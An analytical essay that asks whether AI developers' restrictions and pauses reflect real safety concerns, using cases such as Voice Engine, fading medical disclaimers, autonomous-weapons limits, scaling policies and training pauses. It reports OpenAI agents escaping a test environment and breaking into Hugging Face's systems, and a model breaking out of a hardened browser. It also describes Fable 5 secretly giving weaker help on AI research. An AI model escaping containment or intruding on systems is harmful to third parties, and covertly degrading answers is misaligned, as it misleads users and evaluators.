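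OpenAI wrote that any broad release of such technology should come with a tool to verify that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to stop people from creating voices too similar to those of prominent figures. This is close to a release condition, but OpenAI didn't say how well either one had to work, and it left open whether it would ever release the model widely.

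A capability limit is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) dates the model to late 2022. By November 2023 it was producing the six preset voices that any developer could use through the API, so OpenAI could evidently serve it at some scale. A few partners were also testing custom voices. Doctors at one of them restored the speech of a young patient with a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. Withholding the model therefore denied its benefits to people who could have used it well, and OpenAI knew this.

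#### What rivals sold in the meantime

A year after the preview, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* examined voice-cloning products from six companies and found that four lacked basic protection against unauthorised copying. IT Brew (2025) reports that these four, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, required little more than ticking a box to confirm that the user had the right to clone the voice. Descript made users record a consent statement, but Consumer Reports thought users could easily get round this.

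So there was a market, and companies were serving it with weak safeguards. OpenAI could have joined them with a model it had owned since 2022. The new speech models it released in March 2025 still worked only with preset voices, though The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to allow custom ones.

#### How far OpenAI has opened access

OpenAI has since loosened the restriction in stages. In December 2025 it gave more customers access to Custom Voices, which can copy a voice from a recording. In OpenAI's *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) wrote that the company was limiting the feature to eligible customers "to ensure safe use of this technology". Those customers had to go through its sales team.

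That limit was still there in late October 2026, according to OpenAI's developer guide. An approved customer has to upload two recordings. In one, the speaker reads a fixed consent sentence, and the recording fails if they depart from the script. The other is the voice sample to copy, which must come from the same person. Each organisation can make at most 20 such voices.

On 16 October OpenAI had also let all API customers create a new voice from a written description, such as "a warm adult voice with a mid-range pitch". This doesn't require a recording of anyone, and OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person. OpenAI continued to restrict cloning while offering custom voices this way, which suggests that the restriction really is about copying people.

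The outcome is "kept", more than two and a half years after the preview. OpenAI has built the consent check it described in 2024, but the guide doesn't mention a no-go list. That missing tool might explain why access is still limited. OpenAI may also have decided that a consent check isn't enough, since a good clone of the speaker's voice made with someone else's product could pass it.

The reason for the restriction could also be commercial. Salama's post promotes Custom Voices to organisations that want their own "brand voice", and sending those customers to a sales team is a normal way to sell an expensive service. OpenAI hasn't published its eligibility criteria. Eligibility would be a safety measure if OpenAI turned away paying customers whose plans looked risky, but closer to a sales policy if it accepted nearly everyone who could afford a contract.

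Even so, this is the best evidence of a safety choice among the cases here. The model worked, OpenAI was already serving it, and competitors were selling clones to customers who ticked a box. The evidence would be weaker if OpenAI opened cloning to everyone without the no-go list.

### Medical disclaimers

Chatbots used to tell people fairly often that they weren't doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models released between 2022 and 2025 still did. A disclaimer is a safety measure rather than a missing feature, and developers could be expected to drop it as their models improve.

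The researchers wrote 500 questions based on what patients search for online, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. They also collected 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, and asked the models what each image meant. Between February and April 2025 they submitted every question and image three times to each model that could handle it.

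Under the study's definition, an answer counted only if the model explicitly said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count, so the study probably understates how often models gave some kind of warning.

For the written questions, the results were:

| Year of model's release | Answers with a disclaimer | Models behind the average |
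| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo only |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 (16.5%), GPT-4 Turbo (14.7%), Grok Beta (6%) |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Nine models, from nearly zero to Gemini 1.5 Flash (57.2%) |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2.1%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.8%), GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 (both 0%) |

The first figure comes from a single model, and the mix of companies changes from year to year, so the steady fall in the averages partly reflects which models the researchers had. The 2024 figure is especially misleading. If it is a plain average, Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of it and the other eight models come to just over 1%, so most of the decline would have happened by 2024.

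OpenAI's models give a cleaner comparison because they come from one company, and their disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% to zero. For mammograms, the rate across three versions of GPT-4o fell from 11.7% in May 2024 to 1.7% in August and zero in November, whether or not OpenAI intended the change.

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of images given disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. That drop needs some caution, because they also report that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images. Averaging the four 2025 models equally gives roughly 10%. The fall was still large, but it was far from complete at Google.

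#### Why the disclaimers disappeared

Models that were better at diagnosing the images gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). We would expect this if developers had used disclaimers to make up for inaccurate answers and stopped when the answers improved. But newer models are more accurate and also differ from older ones in many other ways, so we can't identify the cause from this correlation.

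If the disclaimer was a matter of principle, accuracy shouldn't have mattered much, because "I am not a doctor" is just as true of an accurate model as of an inaccurate one. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that even a very accurate model can't replace professional advice, and they want a disclaimer in every medical answer.

The old disclaimers weren't closely matched to the risk, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of its answers on medication and drug interactions, where a wrong answer could poison someone. A developer could reasonably have decided that such an uneven warning wasn't worth keeping, and that people stop reading a sentence they see every day, but nobody seems to have said so publicly.

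Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, gave O'Donnell a commercial explanation in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*. He thinks dropping disclaimers may be one way for companies competing for users to win trust, because people will worry less about false medical advice.

Sharma and colleagues don't report an announcement from any of the companies, and they couldn't link the decline to particular updates because developers don't publish how these safety features work. The study came out in *npj Digital Medicine* in October, according to AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*. The following April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked the companies about their chatbots' medical answers. OpenAI and Google declined to comment, and DeepSeek and xAI didn't respond.

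Anthropic did respond, saying that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits as an AI when people ask medical questions. This is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% that Sharma and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Anthropic was speaking about a year after those tests, when it had newer models, and advice to see a doctor might count as acknowledging a limit. Anthropic also said that its usage policy requires a qualified professional to review AI-assisted decisions about diagnosis and patient care, but a patient is much less likely to read that policy than a sentence in the answer.

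This case falls under "lifted in silence", but it gives the critics less support than they might like. Developers may have removed the disclaimers on purpose, or the disclaimers may have faded as a side effect of training models to give answers that people prefer. OpenAI or Google could settle this for their own models by publishing the instructions they used to train them on medical questions before and after the change.

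### Anthropic and fully autonomous weapons

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Its explanation is unusually useful because it gives separate reasons that would stop applying at different times.

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 26 February that neither use had ever been part of Anthropic's contracts and that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand.

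In one sentence, Amodei argued that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that Anthropic wouldn't knowingly supply a product that put soldiers and civilians at risk. The company had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but he said the department hadn't accepted.

He also argued that without proper oversight, such weapons couldn't be relied on to show the judgment that professional troops do, and that they needed guardrails that didn't yet exist. He objected to surveillance on political grounds. AI can combine scattered data about someone's movements, web browsing and associations into a complete picture of their life.

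| Argument | Amodei's words | Type of limit | What would end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons: reliability | "simply not reliable enough" | Capability limit | More reliable models |
| Weapons: oversight | "proper guardrails, which don't exist today" | Missing safeguard | Building the guardrails |
| Surveillance | "incompatible with democratic values" | Principled restriction | A change of values |

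Only the surveillance objection would clearly still apply to a better model, and it would get stronger, since a more capable system would be better at surveillance. The oversight argument would still apply for a while, because a weapon could identify targets very accurately and still lack a way for a commander to call it off. That argument would no longer apply once someone built the controls.

Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he did not argue that machines should never decide to kill people. Someone who opposes these weapons on principle agrees with Anthropic's conclusion for now, but for different reasons.

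#### The Pentagon's reply

Fortune (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted "to personally control the U.S military". According to Amodei, the department threatened to stop using Anthropic's models, label the company a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards.

Michael's insults don't address whether the models are reliable, but there is a more serious argument behind them about who should decide. Elected officials and courts can hold the armed forces to account for how they use a weapon, while nobody elected Anthropic. Amodei accepted part of this when he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. If reliability is the only problem, the department could say that it will test the system itself and decide when it is good enough.

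Anthropic's best answer is that a supplier also has a say in what it sells. An engine maker can refuse to supply an engine for conditions in which it expects the engine to fail, even though it doesn't choose an air force's missions. That answer works well for the reliability argument but less well for surveillance, where Anthropic was objecting to a use that might be legal and that the product might handle perfectly.

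Another report in Fortune (2026) says that Anthropic had received new contract language, which it thought made "virtually no progress" on either exception, and that it was still willing to negotiate. By refusing, Anthropic risked its contract and its standing with the government. Taking that risk is evidence that it meant the refusal in February 2026, but doesn't show how long it would keep refusing if its models became more reliable.

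#### A reason with an expiry date

The reliability argument stops applying once the technology improves. Amodei made this fairly plain by writing about "today" and offering to help fix the problem.

Stating a capability limit openly is the most honest way to present it. Anthropic publicly told a major customer that its product wasn't good enough for a job the customer wanted done. Because Anthropic didn't present this shortcoming as a permanent value, nobody who read the statement closely should feel misled if the policy changes later. Outside experts could also, in principle, test the claim.

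The same features make it the weakest form of promise. Anthropic has committed to withholding a weapon that, by its own account, wouldn't work properly. That is careful, but the commitment doesn't cover a weapon that does work, which is the one the military would most want and Anthropic would gain the most by selling.

The date is also vague. Suppose a future system attacks the wrong target in one of every thousand decisions, and trained soldiers in the same conditions do so in two. Anthropic hasn't said whether that would be reliable enough, or who would run the tests. It could turn its reason into a release condition by naming an acceptable error rate and an independent tester. It could also say which forms of human oversight it would still require for a system that passed, and those requirements would continue to apply as models improved.

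If Anthropic supplies such a weapon after publishing good test results and building the guardrails, it will have acted consistently with its 2026 statement. If it supplies one without them, the reliability argument will look like a convenient way to refuse. If it keeps refusing after both conditions are met, it must have had another objection that it left out of the statement.

### The four cases compared

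| Case | Reason given for the restriction | What happened later | Outcome | What this supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep research in the API | None in the current system card, though OpenAI was studying persuasion | New framework without persuasion in April 2025, API access in June | Rule rewritten, then lifted in silence | Unfinished engineering at least as likely as a safety choice |
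| Voice Engine | Misuse of copied voices | Consent check built, cloning still limited to eligible customers in late 2026 | Kept, but loosened | A safety choice, possibly with a commercial motive as well |
| Medical disclaimers | No clear public reason | Nearly gone from most companies' 2025 models | Lifted in silence | Caution that faded as models improved, cause unknown |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Unreliable models and missing guardrails | By Anthropic's account, neither condition met as of February 2026 | Kept so far | An openly stated capability limit and a missing safeguard |

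Developers kept the restriction in half of the rows, but this doesn't show that they keep half of their restrictions overall, because famous cases are not a representative sample. A restriction becomes famous when a company withholds something impressive, reverses itself or quarrels with a government. A company that quietly refuses to offer the same unsafe feature for five years gives journalists nothing to report. Unannounced changes are also easy to miss. The disappearing disclaimers came to light only because three researchers tested the models with thousands of questions and images.

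A fair estimate would need a list that someone drew up before knowing the outcomes. For example, a researcher could list every restriction in the system cards and usage policies that the large developers published in one month, then check each one two years later.

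## Checking promises, costs and outside evidence

Tracking a restriction for two years gives good evidence, but a customer or regulator often needs an answer sooner. They can look for things a developer would be unlikely to do if safety were not the real reason for the restriction, such as committing in advance to a test it could fail, giving up something valuable, or letting outsiders examine evidence it could have kept private.

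### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out in advance the *capability thresholds*, or levels of dangerous ability, that would require specific safeguards. One example is the ability to give serious help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. Once a model reached a threshold, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards working or hold the model back. In May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold.

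Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself, so the check was not independent. But the rule was public, so outsiders could compare it with what the company did.

Anthropic had also committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios reports that Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026, in a new version of the policy. The new version kept the capability thresholds, but as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself remained committed to, among other things, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and explaining how major new models changed its analysis.

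Anthropic's reason for the change was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". This is a serious argument, because a careful company that stops loses its influence over what the leading models are like. However, Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It had more to lose by keeping the promise in February 2026, the month its staff began using Mythos. The timing doesn't prove that Mythos prompted the change, and Anthropic later judged that the model hadn't reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

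### The publication Anthropic may have missed

Mythos soon tested the duties that remained. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of a new model's risks in two situations:

- It publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report.
- It determined that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. In this case it had 30 days to publish.

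Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos on 7 April, the day it announced the model. An online post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that this was probably too late under the first rule and possibly under the second.

Many of Anthropic's launch partners had already used Mythos for several weeks. In its system card, Anthropic applied the public-deployment rule to the April release, although only about fifty organisations had access. The post's author sees no principled definition of "public" that includes those fifty but excludes the launch partners, whose systems run much of the internet.

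A commenter who doesn't work at Anthropic replied that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use the model. On that reading, Mythos didn't trigger the first rule, and the passage in the system card may have been left over from when Anthropic planned a wider release. The leaked draft of the Mythos announcement gives this some support, since it described gradually expanding access. Another commenter, tired of such defences, complained that Anthropic implies it will do something and then retreats to the literal wording.

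The 30-day rule is harder to apply. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on 24 February, so the earliest deadline was 25 March. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic "determines" that the model is risky enough, and the policy set no date for that decision. Anthropic rated the risk from the model's own misaligned behaviour "very low, but higher than for previous models". The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether that counted as significant. Claude thought Anthropic had probably broken the rule, but the author found the case unclear.

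Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic kept its promise, because the policy didn't define "public deployment" and let the company choose when the deadline period began. This finding matters more than the delay itself, since a document that arrived a few weeks late probably did little harm. One proposal is to count any use outside Anthropic as public, and another is to require the risk decision before internal use begins. Either change would make a future breach much easier to recognise.

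### OpenAI's rule for critical capabilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a more definite trigger. It had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

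According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements on 7 August 2026, when it could not yet rule out that the model was Critical. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was Critical, after the model broke out of a hardened browser's defences in expert-led tests.

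OpenAI had published the rule years earlier and acted before it was sure the rule applied, which is good evidence that the threshold affected its decisions. OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and released Astra two days after confirming the rating. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the company was rewriting the framework. The new version will be a weaker check if it no longer requires a pause at the Critical level.

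### What the two slowdowns cost

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed the training of new models in 2026, but at different stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes later, it attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well.

| | OpenAI, from August | Anthropic, from November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run | Pretraining of the next model |
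| How long | Two weeks for the latest models meant for release, longer for the largest run | At least six weeks |
| Stated reason | Astra's cyber abilities and a security incident | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| Other costs | Monitoring that uses a lot of computing power | More than 100 technical staff moved to other work |
| What continued | Smaller training runs | Other research and all current products |

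In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, it said the training pause came after the incident and was meant to harden its systems. The two statements are compatible, but they differ in how much emphasis they place on the incident.

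OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays" to the company's research. It also estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. This expense is more persuasive than the two-week pause in one respect, because OpenAI has to keep paying it for as long as the monitoring continues.

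OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. About three weeks later its agents escaped again, and the company paused training a second time, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The first round of security upgrades hadn't been enough. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described stronger isolation and the return to frontier training.

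The second pause makes it less likely that the first was only for show, since OpenAI stopped again when the problem came back. It also shows that a company can make a real sacrifice and still resume too early. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued in August that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however many weeks that takes.

Anthropic's six-week delay became public on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our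 safety and security progress by January". Johnson describes a delay to a model's release, but Amodei was describing a model whose pretraining hadn't begun. The pause on general releases was a separate decision.

Anthropic may have given up more by moving staff than by delaying the training run. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the 100-plus employees moved to safety work came from the teams that make new models more capable. If they are still on safety work in the spring, Anthropic will have lost much more than six weeks of one training run.

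### A large cost and a small effect on risk

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the estimate comes from the group's model of how AI speeds up AI research. The group uses it to project when AI will reach various milestones and how far a policy would push those dates back. Results vary widely, so the group reports the median. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of this delay.

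| Policy | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait before using each new model to improve the next | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

Both rows assume that the policy continues as AI increasingly improves itself, so the delay recurs with each new model. A single late training run is a one-time delay, and Anthropic's other research continues during it. The run that starts in January can use what the researchers learn in November and December, so it presumably makes up much of the lost time.

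A delay can be expensive for a company but barely postpone a danger. For example, two developers might be on course to reach the same dangerous capability three days apart. If the first waits six weeks, the capability arrives only three days later than it would have, but the company that waited is now 39 days behind its rival and may lose customers throughout that time.

The estimate also leaves out part of what Anthropic was trying to achieve. If six weeks of work stops a thief from copying the next model, the risk falls even though the dangerous capability arrives on almost the same day. The two-to-three-day figure is a good reason to doubt that the delay gave the world much more time. But we can't use it to judge whether Anthropic meant what it said, because that depends on how much the company gave up.

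Critics had a similar complaint about the 14-day wait, which Anthropic adopted as an experiment while proposing that the law require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving in fog near the Grand Canyon and said the offer amounted to slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Häggström may be right that this is far too little, but a small sacrifice can still be sincere, even though it is easier to fake than a large one.

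### Whether the delays suited the companies anyway

A company gives up little by delaying work it hadn't planned to do in those weeks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the chips would have stayed busy, and calling the ordinary schedule a "delay" would flatter the company.

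Nobody outside Anthropic can easily rule this out, because the company announced the delay after it had begun and measured it against a November start date it hadn't published. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would be egregious to hide and that somebody would blow the whistle. That is somewhat reassuring, but staff wouldn't necessarily see a slow period on the schedule as misconduct. Moving 100 people to safety work is better evidence against the theory, unless they had little else to do until January and then go straight back to their old work.

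The delay may also have put Anthropic at less risk of falling behind than usual because, as a third commenter noted, OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn. A fourth pointed out that the wait would end at about the time the new Congress took its seats, and suspected a political motive. The dates do coincide, but a six-week wait from late November would end near the start of January whatever the motive.

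Investors didn't treat the announcement as bad news. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. Investors may have thought the delay would cost the company little, or liked the prospect of a law that would slow everyone down, but one morning's share price isn't enough to tell which.

OpenAI had its own reasons to slow down. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, and the risk of lawsuits alone would lead any business to secure its equipment after that. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons both to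 look responsible and to keep releasing products.

Competitive pressure was mixed. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had maintained that the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI could have used that as an excuse to continue. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by 2 September, Anthropic had disclosed a temporary pause in some of its own advanced training.

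On the whole, OpenAI's slowdown is better documented than Anthropic's but looks less voluntary. OpenAI named the work it stopped and the date it restarted the largest run, but a break-in and its own framework had left it little choice. Anthropic chose to wait without an incident forcing it to, but it has published much less that others could use to check what it gave up by waiting.

In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei claims more broadly that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees in part, replying that Anthropic sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He adds that at other times circumstances leave it no choice, in ways that aren't obvious. Someone with access to Anthropic's internal schedules could tell some of these cases apart.

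### What embedded evaluators can check

Since October 2026, a few outsiders have had that kind of access, or something close to it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would work inside the company. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. In November, OpenAI described a different arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

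| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they see | Roughly what an employee sees | What falls within a scope agreed with each group |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow cuts | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report | They publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |

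METR's position at Anthropic is stronger on paper, because its staff can look for problems that nobody thought to include in an agreement. OpenAI has given access to more groups, which matters if one of them is too friendly or misses something. Johnson also lists SecureBio and Accenture among the evaluators with "employee-like access" at Anthropic, but in its October announcement Anthropic gave its other evaluators less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

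Amodei wants a law under which such evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as described. That job would probably include checking readiness. If a developer said it was holding back a model because its filters kept failing, an evaluator could read the test results and ask the engineers.

A claim about computing power would be harder to check. The evaluator would need forecasts of customer demand, delivery dates for new chips and the cost of each query. Many employees never see those figures, and a safety evaluator might have no reason to ask for them. Companies also tend to treat them as confidential. An evaluator could discover that limited serving capacity had kept a model from being released, and then have to cut the supporting numbers from the report.

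Anthropic could address much of this by asking METR whether the company had a pretraining run scheduled for November, with chips assigned to it. METR could answer yes or no without revealing the number of chips. Its staff were already inside the company when the pretraining delay began, so they could answer better than an auditor who arrived in January.

### What disclosure laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish some safety information, but neither makes a company explain why a feature is missing.

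SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

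The California report therefore covers the restriction, which helps with the first step of keeping a record, but it doesn't have to give the reason. The duty to report begins when a developer releases a model, so it doesn't apply to models kept inside the company, which outsiders know least about.

SB 53 prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements, including voluntary ones, about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The law covers disasters that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

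A company might break this rule if it blamed a delay on the danger of biological weapons while its managers knew the only cause was a chip shortage. A company that gave a false safety reason for withholding a voice-cloning tool or an erotic chatbot probably wouldn't, because those harms are usually too small for the rule to cover. Even in the first case, a prosecutor would have to prove what the managers knew. If the danger and the shortage were both holding up the release, citing only the danger might be misleading, but it wouldn't be plainly false.

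Developers must also follow the frameworks they publish under SB 53. Breaking a promise could therefore break the law, but only if the promise is in the framework. A developer can keep its more ambitious commitments in a voluntary policy and write a separate document to meet legal requirements. OpenAI, for example, wrote a separate document for the California and EU rules.

### Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research

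In June 2026, people learned from Fable 5's published system card that Anthropic was quietly limiting the model's help with building frontier language models. Anthropic made the limit visible after they protested.

A researcher at a small laboratory might have asked Fable 5 why a training run kept failing. If the rule applied, the researcher might have received a plausible but worse answer and spent a week following it. An evaluator comparing models on AI research could have given Fable 5 a low score and concluded that it wasn't very good at the work. In both cases, a deliberate restriction would have looked like a capability limit. This is the reverse of a developer presenting a capability limit as a safety choice.

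Anthropic's worry about developers without adequate safeguards is reasonable, because a strong model can speed up the work of anyone who builds strong models, including careless developers. But those developers are Anthropic's competitors, so a rule that slows them down also protects its sales. Anthropic has both a safety reason and a commercial reason for the rule, so the rule's existence can't show which mattered more.

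The secrecy is more informative. One safety argument for it is that a visible block encourages people to rephrase the request. But attackers have at least as much reason to keep trying with requests about cybersecurity or biology, and Fable 5 did notify users when it blocked those. A hidden limit also keeps a rival from simply switching to another company's model. This would help Anthropic both slow down unsafe development and compete.

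Anthropic gave up little by ending the secrecy, since the limit itself stayed. The protest therefore showed that Anthropic would disclose the restriction, but not whether it would remove it. The protest also showed the value of the system card, though most customers presumably never open a document that long. A sentence on the screen when the restriction applied would have told the affected user much sooner.

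Another test is how Anthropic treats its own researchers. Under the experiment it announced in November, they wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. The rule for Fable 5's customers had no end date. If the danger is AI speeding up AI research, it exists inside Anthropic too. The company can answer that its safeguards are better than other developers', which is consistent with the reason it gave in June. It could support that claim by offering full access to any developer, including a direct competitor, whose safeguards pass the same outside inspection as its own.
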